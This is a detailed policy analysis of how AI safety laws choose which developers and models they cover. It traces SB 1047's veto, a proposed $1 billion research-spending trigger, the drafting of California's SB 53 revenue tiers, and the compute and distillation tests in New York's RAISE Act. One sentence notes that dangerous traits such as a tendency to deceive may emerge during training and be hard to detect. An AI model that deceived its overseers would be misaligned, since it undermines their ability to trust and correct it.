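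Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the veto. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but in their view SB 1047 would "almost certainly" not have covered it. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Other leading developers copied the method, so inference compute came to matter about as much as training compute, at least for the time being.

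The new method also made training compute harder to define. Refinement after pre-training had once taken about 1% of the total, but Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates of 10% to 20% for the newer models. If pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 operations and refinement makes up 15% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26. The model is then above SB 1047's compute threshold if refinement counts, but below it if only pre-training counts. At the old share of 1%, the model would have been below the threshold either way.

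They list further questions that a legislature would have to settle. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? Does the compute used to generate synthetic data count? If a model keeps learning after release, does all of its later use count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model with less compute, should the law treat the new model as above the threshold too? Each question has several reasonable answers, and two states with similar laws might choose different ones. Like Toner and Fist, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may choose whichever way of counting keeps them below the threshold.

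In his veto message, Newsom seems to favour testing directly for dangerous properties, which would avoid using a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some, such as a tendency to deceive, may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. The public also depends on developers to look for dangerous abilities, and a direct test would give them a reason not to, because finding one would bring them under the law.

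They also reject the other approach suggested by the veto, regulation based on how people use AI, because users can rarely detect or correct a flaw that arose in training. Such laws can also impose more work than SB 1047 would have, because they apply to many more people. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to things such as jobs, loans and healthcare. On their reading, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

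### Risks inside the company

Some of the risks that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan do not come from the properties of any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. The developer might also run dozens of small models that together are as dangerous as one large model, or combine a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons with a weaker model that has it.

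American law already regulates some industries this way. Regulators supervise many financial firms as a whole, since a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They approve drugs one at a time, since a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because AI systems need continuous monitoring after release.

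These examples support company-wide duties more clearly than a developer-based trigger. A law could use compute to identify developers and then regulate all of their risky activities, including how they vet staff and protect trade secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this option and say it could be "a sensible, intermediate step". Their case for changing the trigger itself therefore depends mainly on o1 and the difficulty of counting compute.

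### A trigger of $1 billion in research spending

The paper's sample wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. That term means work to build advanced models, trained on broad data, that are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the wording illustrative. Legislators could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or require both a certain level of annual spending and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

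Tests based on research spending and revenue can give opposite results. The $1 billion research-spending test would cover a start-up that raises $3 billion from investors and spends half of it on research, even if it has no sales. A test based on the previous year's revenue would exempt the same company until the year after its revenue reached the threshold. A research-spending test also distinguishes AI developers from supermarkets, which addresses one of the California Report's objections to company-size tests.

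It does less well on measurability and external verifiability. Companies do not normally publish a figure for "covered" AI research, and a large technology company would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a shared data centre's cost to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for raising this kind of question, but their own definition raises several too. The accounting matters less for a company that spends $10 billion a year than for one that spends about $1 billion, but compute accounting also matters less for models far above a compute threshold.

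They argue that legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models do. A high threshold would also exempt start-ups and let regulators focus their limited expertise on the five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems.

One objection the paper answers is that a developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. However, their sample text does not combine the spending of related companies, so a legislature that adopted it would have to rely on those other areas of law. SB 53 avoids some of this uncertainty by counting affiliates' revenue,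 although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies could still structure their operations to stay under its revenue threshold.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and warn that strict controls on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty. Their proposal does not resolve Newsom's worry about small, dangerous models.

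### Four invented developers

The table applies several triggers to hypothetical developers. The last column uses $1 billion for the combined test, although Ball and Ramakrishnan did not specify an amount.

| Developer | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion | 10^26 operations and AI research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
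| Start-up with no sales, $600 million in research spending and a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and $250 million to train | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI company with $3 billion in revenue, $4 billion in research spending and no model above 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue and $40 million in AI research spending | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
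| Biology firm with $5 million in revenue and a small model that can design toxins | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of these triggers covers the biology firm, which is the kind of developer Newsom warned about. Only a test of what its model can do or how people use it would cover the firm. The AI company in the second row could build very capable reasoning models without passing 10^26 operations, which shows why Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending trigger to a compute trigger. The California Report's filter would also miss that company if set at 10^26 operations.

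The three positions differ most on the start-up. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept exempting it to keep the burden off smaller companies. Bommasani and colleagues would first ask what the law is for, because exempting the start-up makes sense if the aim is to encourage new companies but not if it is to prevent misuse of the start-up's model. Newsom would presumably ask what the model could do.

### Who influenced the drafters

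The veto led directly to the California Report, which Newsom commissioned. He may also have influenced SB 53 through his staff. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said at a hearing on 11 September 2025 that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Billen did not say which changes the administration had requested, so his testimony does not show that Newsom wanted a revenue test.

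The evidence that the California Report influenced the bill is much stronger. Wiener told the same hearing that SB 53 incorporated parts of it, and Encode AI (2025) had announced in July that the amendments would "codify" the group's recommendations. Both needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned the report, which gave them a reason to stress the connection, so the bill's wording is better evidence than their statements.

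The 8 July text of SB 53, dated three weeks after the report, let California's Attorney General redefine which developers the bill covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Attorney General had to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply, how complex the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These factors closely match the report's criteria of determination time, measurability and external verifiability. SB 1047 had given its agency a different list of factors, which included none of these three.

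The report's influence on the revenue test is less straightforward. The committee cited the report's criticism of compute when explaining why the bill needed a second threshold, and took the initial revenue figure from a proposal by Anthropic. But Bommasani and colleagues had suggested revenue as a way to protect start-ups, not to remedy compute's weaknesses, and had warned against generic company-size tests. The report can therefore explain why the bill added a second test and partly why that test was revenue, but it also contains the main argument against using revenue.

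The only evidence that Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper influenced the bill is timing. The paper appeared on 7 July, the bill still had only a compute test on 8 July, and by the hearing on 16 July Wiener had agreed to add a revenue test. But Anthropic published its proposal on the same day as the paper, and the committee credited Anthropic and did not mention Ball and Ramakrishnan in its explanation of the revenue test.

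The paper is linked to the California Report through Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan thanked him for comments on their draft, and the Carnegie Endowment, which he heads, published the paper. This shows contact between the two groups of experts, but not with Wiener's office. Ball later spoke as an outside commentator in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, where he gave SB 53 roughly a 75% chance of becoming law by the end of September.

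SB 53 eventually combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a dollar threshold for the company, which resembles the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan described as an intermediate step. But their dollar threshold was based on a company's spending on AI research, while SB 53's is based on its total revenue. The California Report had listed compute and revenue as possible thresholds before their paper appeared, so the drafters could have chosen this combination without reading the paper.

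## How did SB 53 arrive at two tiers and a $500 million revenue line?

On 8 July 2025, SB 53 covered every developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Over the next two months the Assembly added a revenue test of $100 million, raised it to $500 million, and then created lighter duties for the developers the test had left out. Wiener and the committees explained why they wanted a revenue test, but not why the figure became $500 million.

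The table shows how far the bill's safety and transparency duties would apply to three hypothetical companies under each of the four texts. Each company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and they differ only in annual revenue.

| Text | Revenue line | Company with $50 million | Company with $300 million | Company with $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | None | Full | Full | Full |
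| 16 July (committee amendments) | $100 million | None | Full | Full |
| 2 September | $500 million | None | None | Full |
| 5 September (signed 29 September) | $500 million, including affiliates | Lighter | Lighter | Full |

### From one tier to two

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the 8 July definition in its analysis for a 16 July hearing. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The bill defined a foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, produced general-purpose output and could adapt to a wide range of tasks, so a system built only to design drugs did not count, however much compute it used.

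Despite the name, this definition did not measure the developer's size. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that the text had no dollar threshold, unlike New York's bill. The drafters expected the compute test to exclude small companies by itself. According to one of the bill's findings, a threshold of 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

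At the hearing stage, Wiener agreed to the committee's amendments, which kept the compute test and added a second condition, that the person had annual gross revenues above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. The amendments appear to have deleted the finding about highly resourced developers, since they reletter the findings after it, and the signed law does not contain it. The committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote, despite what Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) called "renewed tech objections".

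The $500 million revenue threshold entered the bill on 2 September, three days before the second tier. According to LegiScan, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill "as amended" on 29 August, and the Assembly next changed the text on 2 September. A floor analysis of that text by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the threshold as $500 million but still describes a single class of large developers. Under the version it describes, a developer with a very large model and $400 million in revenue would have had no transparency duties.

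The 5 September amendments replaced "large developer" with two terms. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model whose training uses more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Newsom signed this version.

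The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the lighter duties for smaller developers among the ways the bill had narrowed since July. The final text is narrower for companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but wider for those below $100 million, which the July amendments had exempted entirely. Billen, testifying for Encode, described the change as "new transparency requirements for small developers", according to the CalMatters transcript.

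The September text also applied the duties to fewer models. Under the July versions, if a company met the compute test, the duties covered all of its foundation models. A large developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol only if it explained how it had decided that the model posed no material catastrophic risk. Under the signed law, the safety and transparency duties apply only to models that have themselves passed 10^26 operations.

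Suppose a company trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a small reasoning model with 2 × 10^25. The July version of the bill would have required the company to include the small model in its protocol or explain why it didn't. The signed law lets the company leave the small model out without explanation. SB 53 thus moved away from the company-wide regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended, in the same weeks that it gained a company-based test similar to theirs.

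### What counts towards 10^26 operations

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the signed text. The compute total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." to an earlier foundation model.

Under this clause, refinement after pre-training counts, but the clause doesn't answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about synthetic data and work repeated after a crash. The total also accumulates across versions. A developer that starts with a model of 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 1.5 × 10^25 in each of two updates reaches 1.1 × 10^26 with the second update, although no single run crossed the threshold.

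The July committee amendments lack the words "the developer applies", which matter to anyone who builds on an open model. The July clause counted the original run and any later modifications without specifying who performed them. On a literal reading, a company that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it slightly had trained a model above the threshold. If its revenue exceeded $100 million, it would have been a large developer.

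The September text prevents this in two places. It counts the developer's own modifications, and it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. So a company that adds 10^24 operations to someone else's model is not covered.

The new wording leaves a gap when companies share the training of a model. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 3 × 10^25, the finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26. Two subsidiaries of the same parent could also argue that neither had crossed the threshold, because the law combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. SB 53's definitions lack SB 1047's rule that a "person" includes a group acting in concert, though a court might still treat the two subsidiaries as one developer.

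Under the signed text, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the term more loosely, as someone who "plans to train" a frontier model and has access to enough compute. A company that "has trained" one frontier model remains a frontier developer even if it moves on to smaller models. In practice it would then have few new duties, because most of them concern frontier models.

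### Whose revenue counts

The July amendments counted only the revenue of the person who trained the model. A large corporation could have avoided the bill by placing its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The signed law prevents this by also counting the revenue of affiliates, defined as anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue is a large frontier developer if it belongs to a group with $50 billion in revenue.

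An investor's revenue counts toward the $500 million line only if the investor controls the developer, so a start-up can raise billions from a large technology company and still be judged on its own revenue. The law does not define control, which could cause disputes when an investor holds a large minority stake or has special voting rights.

The test counts all of a company's revenue, from any source and any place. Most laboratories inside large corporations are therefore clearly above the line. A retailer with $50 billion in sales would have the full duties from its first frontier model, while an AI company with $450 million in sales and a better model would have the lighter ones.

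A company's tier is set each January by its revenue in the preceding calendar year. If a frontier developer earns $200 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it stays in the lower tier in 2027 and moves up on 1 January 2028. During 2027, it could release several powerful models with only a basic report on each.

The legislature indexed SB 1047's dollar amounts to inflation, but not SB 53's $500 million revenue line. At 3% inflation, that line would fall to about $431 million in today's money after five years. SB 53 also dropped the cost test from the compute threshold, so the lower tier will take in companies that spend less and less on training as chips get cheaper.

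### The duties of each tier

The table's second column lists what every frontier developer must do, and the third lists what large frontier developers must also do.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Nothing | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
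| Report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, a way to contact the developer, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
| Models used inside the company | Nothing | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
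| Serious incidents | Tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make no such statement about compliance with the framework |
| Employees who report dangers | Do not silence or retaliate against them, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
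| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic report does not have to mention danger, and a developer could take most of it from an ordinary product page. The incident rule is harder for a small company to meet, because the company must recognise a serious event and report it on time, but the law does not require it to have a procedure for detecting such events.

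SB 53's penalty clause also excludes smaller frontier developers. It applies only to a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue that conceals an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. Even for a company just above the revenue line, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

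The whistleblower rules have their own remedies, which apply to both tiers. An employee can ask a court to stop retaliation, and the court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. Once the employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An employee of a smaller frontier developer can therefore safely tell the Attorney General that the company hid an incident, even though the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty under SB 53 for hiding it. Other laws may still apply, since SB 53 leaves existing obligations in place.

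Wiener told the September hearing that whistleblower protections also apply to smaller models. They do, but only at frontier developers, which are companies that have at least begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Employees there may report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models, but employees of other companies gain no new protections. Within frontier developers, the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The September amendments removed contractors, including outside testers, from coverage.

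### The reasons for a revenue test

In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for adding revenue to the trigger. It quoted the California Report's conclusion that compute works best as an initial filter, and wrote that Wiener had agreed to a second threshold "in response to these concerns". It added that the change would limit the bill to major developers and avoid undue burdens on smaller start-ups.

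The report's concerns do not support a revenue test. Adding a revenue requirement to a compute test can only remove developers from coverage, so it cannot bring in the dangerous models that the compute test misses. The committee also did not mention that the report had cautioned against generic company-size tests, the kind the committee was adopting.

Sparing start-ups is a better reason, and the California Report accepted it as a use for revenue. But the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, and other supporters had told the committee that the compute test already spared start-ups. They wrote that developers above 10^26 operations were spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars", and that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies". If so, the revenue test helped only companies that could spend hundreds of millions on a model before they earned $100 million a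 year, and those companies, though they may be young, can afford someone to write a safety plan.

The argument gets stronger as chips get cheaper, because fairly small companies can then cross the compute threshold, and a revenue test would protect them. The committee did not make this argument, although it would have justified the amendment better than the argument the committee took from the expert report.

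### Anthropic's proposal and the part California left out

The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, published on 7 July, recommended applying transparency rules only to the largest developers of the most capable models. It suggested identifying them by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending.

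Anthropic gave two examples of a cutoff: annual revenue "on the order of $100 million" and research or capital spending "on the order of $1 billion annually". It said it had discussed both figures internally and invited start-ups to comment on them. Nine days later, the revenue figure appeared in the committee's amendments. The committee called it "a threshold recently referenced by Anthropic", but neither Anthropic nor the committee offered a calculation to support it.

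The committee did not adopt the spending alternative, and this omission may matter more than the amount. Anthropic joined its two examples with "or", so a company that met either one would have been covered. Suppose a start-up with no sales spends $1.5 billion a year on research and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic's version would have covered it, the July amendments would have exempted it, and the signed law gives it the lighter duties with no fines. The start-up could afford to comply with the full duties, and its models may be as capable as those of any company in the upper tier.

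The committee gave no reason for leaving spending out. It could reasonably have excluded research spending as hard to verify, but that reason does not apply to capital spending, which companies record in their ordinary accounts.

Anthropic (2026) kept the alternative, proposing to cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. By then Anthropic had adopted California's dollar figure, but it counted only revenue from AI.

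### Why $500 million?

For the September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. The committee did not connect the new revenue line to any particular concern.

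The other legislative documents do not explain why the line was set at $500 million. On 20 August the Assembly Committee on Appropriations discussed what the bill would cost the state, including about $2 million a year for the Department of Justice, but not the revenue line. The floor analysis of 2 September repeats July's explanation about not overburdening smaller start-ups but substitutes the new number. The Senate's floor analysis of the final text gives the figure without a reason.

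Wiener came closest to explaining the $500 million figure at the hearing on 11 September, when he said that he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on "say a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI". That is a reason to draw a line somewhere below those three companies, but it would justify $100 million or $1 billion equally well.

The opponents' published arguments do not explain the $500 million figure either. Nobody asked for that figure in the letters that the committees quoted. The Chamber of Progress objected in July to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was in neither the 8 July text nor the committee's amendments. It wanted a threshold based on capabilities, deployment and use. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed judging developers by their size at all.

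Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million had the most to gain from the increase, and any of them could have asked for it privately. Newsom's staff could have too, and Billen said they had a part in the final round of negotiations. But he was describing the amendments that brought the bill back to committee, and the $500 million figure was in the text before then, so his testimony is weak evidence about where the figure came from.

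The stated aim of protecting start-ups also does not easily explain the increase. Lighter duties weaken the case for exempting companies, yet the legislature raised the revenue line fivefold in the same weeks that it dropped the audits and cut the largest fine by 90 percent. The changes look more like parts of a bargain than conclusions about which companies could bear the cost. If the lower tier was part of that bargain, it gave supporters back some coverage of the companies that the higher line had exempted.

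### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, it approved of the focus on "large companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and of the exemptions for smaller ones, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. It wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, such as publishing safety policies and reports on new models. It feared that without a law, developers might cut back these programmes to compete.

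Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in the bill as well as a stated concern for safety. It was already paying for most of what SB 53 required, and the law would hold its largest rivals to the same practices. This explains why a company might welcome a law that covers it, though it does not make Anthropic's argument wrong. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) gives the same public reason for the endorsement, that developers like Anthropic should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks.

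The Senate's floor analysis does not list Anthropic among supporters as of 9 September, but the Assembly committee's list for the hearing two days later does. Anthropic seems to have registered its support only after the final amendments. Its letter shows that it accepted the $500 million line, but gives no sign that the company had asked for it.

OpenAI and Meta are not on the list of supporters or the list of opponents. Assemblymember Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position. He replied that he could not speak for them, and gave the same answer when she remarked that he had met with them. Either company may still have favored or opposed the bill, since companies can negotiate in private or leave public opposition to trade associations.

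### "Model risk, not developer size"

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made the most developed objection to the trigger. It wrote to Wiener in July with a coalition of technology trade groups. It wrote again in September with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet. In both letters, the groups argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size" and opposed the bill unless it was amended.

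CalChamber's argument did not fit the bill's text when CalChamber first made it. CalChamber was responding to the 8 July version, whose only numerical test was the compute used to train a model. The coalition inferred a focus on the developer's resources from the term "large developer" and from the finding about highly resourced companies. Four days after the letter, the committee added a test of developer size at its hearing, which made CalChamber's main complaint more accurate.

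Some of the coalition's other July complaints match later changes. The coalition objected that the bill did not define a "frontier" model and that it required developers to justify leaving a model out of their safety protocols. The September text defined the term and dropped that requirement. The coalition also objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered" authority over the definition, and the legislature removed that authority. The letter probably had some influence on these changes, since the committee wrote that it was answering opposition concerns. On developer size, the legislature moved in the opposite direction from what the coalition wanted.

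The September letter accurately quotes the California Report's caution against company-size tests, including its example of DeepSeek, but its account of SB 53 is less reliable. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote that the bill covered models above 10^26 operations "but only if" their developers had at least $500 million in annual revenue. They referred explicitly to the 5 September text, which also covers every developer of such models with less revenue.

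Correcting the mistake weakens the associations' objection, but it still has some force because the bill reserves its main safety duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue must report serious incidents, publish basic facts about its models and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. It does not have to publish a safety framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk, and it cannot be fined under the act.

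A capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations, as in the associations' DeepSeek example, is outside SB 53 because of the compute test, so deleting the revenue test would not bring it in. The example would instead support a lower compute threshold or a direct test of what models can do, and either would cover more companies. The associations asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models", which on its face would extend the heavier duties to small developers, although they complained in the same letter about the bill's cost to responsible developers.

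They did not say how a developer or a regulator would measure model risk. The July letter suggested the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for evaluating capabilities. Until such benchmarks exist, the proposal has the same problem as Newsom's veto message, because someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

Dixon put the stronger version of the objection to Wiener in person, saying that dangerous actors "may be under 500 million" and so escape notice. Wiener answered that he was "striking a balance", that start-ups lack the resources of large companies, and that all frontier developers would have some obligations. He also pointed out that few laboratories can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that employees who saw a danger could report it under the whistleblower rules.

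In SB 53's findings, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting to regulate a company well behind the leaders may be reasonable. But the finding justifies the revenue line less well, because a start-up with little revenue and a model trained with far more than 10^26 operations may already be at the frontier.

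## What did the RAISE Act cover when New York's legislature passed it?

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025 applied to any "large developer", regardless of revenue. A large developer was a person that had trained at least one "frontier model" and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A model was a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. A smaller model trained on a frontier model's output (distillation) was also a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million.

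### From the March prints to the June prints

New York issues a new print of a bill each time the sponsors amend it. Open States, a website that tracks legislation, lists Assembly prints from 5 March, 16 May and 9 June 2025, and Senate prints from 27 March, 3 June and 9 June. In the copies published by the New York State Senate, the two houses' first prints have the same definitions as each other, and so do their last prints.

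| | First prints (March) | Senate print of 3 June | Final prints (9 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that counts towards cost | All compute used in training, at average cloud market prices | The same, at average published prices | The final training run only, at average published prices |
| Frontier model, main test | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Frontier model, by distillation | At any cost | At any cost | Above $5 million |
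| Large developer | One frontier model that cost more than $5 million, and more than $100 million in total | Unchanged | One frontier model, and more than $100 million in total |
| Company about to become a large developer | Must write and publish a safety protocol before training | Must write one and send it to the state before training | No duties before training |
| Link to New York | Not specified | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Unchanged |

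SB 1047 did not specify which market prices to average. The RAISE Act partly resolved this by using the word "published", which excluded prices that large customers negotiate in private. On the illustrative chip used for SB 1047, 10^26 operations cost $208 million at a published price of $3 an hour, but $83 million at a negotiated price of $1.20, so this change could bring a model above the cost threshold.

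The phrase "final training run", by contrast, narrowed the cost test. If a developer spent $70 million on a run that it abandoned and $90 million on the run that produced the model, the cost was arguably $160 million under the March wording and $90 million under the June wording. The phrase applied only to the cost test, so the bill did not settle which runs counted towards 10^26 operations. It also did not specify whether refinement after pre-training was part of the final run.

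Under the March wording, every distilled version was a frontier model, so a laboratory with a $150 million flagship model would have needed a safety protocol for a distilled version that cost $200,000. The June wording moved the $5 million figure from the definition of a large developer to the definition of a frontier model, which freed cheaper distilled versions from the duties and removed their cost from the developer's total spending on frontier models. A company with one $6 million distillation and twenty-four that cost $4 million each had spent $102 million on frontier models by the March definition, but $6 million by the June one.

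Bores seems to have intended the version passed in June all along. About a month before the session ended, he explained in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, that a distilled model counted only if distilling it cost at least $5 million. The New York State Senate's print of 3 June still had no such minimum, so the later change was probably a drafting correction, not a concession.

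The June prints also dropped the duties of companies that were about to qualify. The March version required a company planning its first $150 million model to write a safety protocol before training began, so the company had to forecast its costs. Under the passed text, the company had no duties until it was ready to deploy the model. "Deploy" included using the model inside the company, except to train, develop or evaluate it.

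### What was new compared with SB 1047

The National Law Review's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025) traces the act to lessons from SB 1047's failure. Bores said he started from the public criticism of that bill and accepted perhaps 95% of it. He still kept SB 1047's main test almost intact. To be covered, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train, based on cloud prices when training began. Mowshowitz's objection to requiring both therefore also applies to the RAISE Act.

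The New York bill had no rule on fine-tuning. A company that downloaded an open frontier model and spent $50 million training it further could buy about 3.6 × 10^25 operations at $2 a chip-hour. That would have been enough to make it a developer of a new covered model under SB 1047, but the RAISE Act would have exempted it because it had not itself spent $100 million on frontier models.

That $100 million total was a test of the company, because it added up the developer's spending on compute over its whole history. If two companies released identical distilled models, the law might cover only the one that had made many others before. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls this definition "compute-based", in contrast to the revenue-based one that replaced it in 2026. The old definition did measure compute, but it was already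 partly developer-based.

In most cases, however, the total made no difference, because a company that pays for a model costing more than $100 million has already spent more than $100 million on frontier models. The total could change the result only for companies that built on someone else's model, and it excluded money spent on models below the frontier threshold, as these invented cases show.

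| What the company has trained | Spending that counts | Large developer under the passed text? |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 2 × 10^26 operations, for $150 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Ten models with 8 × 10^25 operations, for $90 million each | None | No |
| One distilled version of a rival's frontier model, for $6 million | $6 million | No |
| Seventeen such distilled versions | $102 million | Yes |
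| Forty distilled versions, for $4 million each | None | No |

The company with ten models has spent six times as much on training as the company with one. A trigger based on all AI spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, would be more likely to cover the company with ten.

### The distillation clause

Bores said he added the distillation clause "largely in response to DeepSeek", whose cheap and capable models had surprised the industry early that year. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's output, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Bores did not want the law to bind only the companies that built models first while others, especially overseas, copied those models and introduced similar risks.

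A compute threshold alone does not cover such copies. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations on the illustrative chip, roughly one twenty-eighth of 10^26. The distillation clause could cover a model of that size because coverage also depended on the model it had learned from.

But the clause would not have covered a developer much like DeepSeek. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled a reported training cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model. A company that distilled one frontier model at that price would have trained a frontier model, but would not have been a large developer until it had distilled seventeen. Bores told Labenz that a future DeepSeek "would actually have all these requirements". He also stressed that the bill did not apply to anyone who had spent less than $100 million. Both statements can be true of a company only if it distils on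 a very large scale or also trains a frontier model at full cost.

Bores accepted that the bill did not cover V3, but for a different reason. He said V3 had learned from OpenAI's o1, which was not a frontier model because it had not used 10^26 operations.

The clause would have mattered more to the leading American laboratories. MultiState notes that developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their flagship models, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. A laboratory that was already a large developer would have had to apply its safety protocol to each distilled version that cost more than $5 million, if the flagship met the main test. This would have closed part of the gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in SB 1047, which did not cover small reasoning models.

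The distillation clause had several loopholes. The final text, as published by the New York State Senate, covered only models distilled from one that had passed the 10^26 and $100 million tests, so it did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model that had not passed them itself. It defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique", which might exclude a company that used the larger model to score a smaller one's answers during reinforcement learning. The smaller model also needed "similar or equivalent capabilities", and a developer could argue that its version was noticeably worse.

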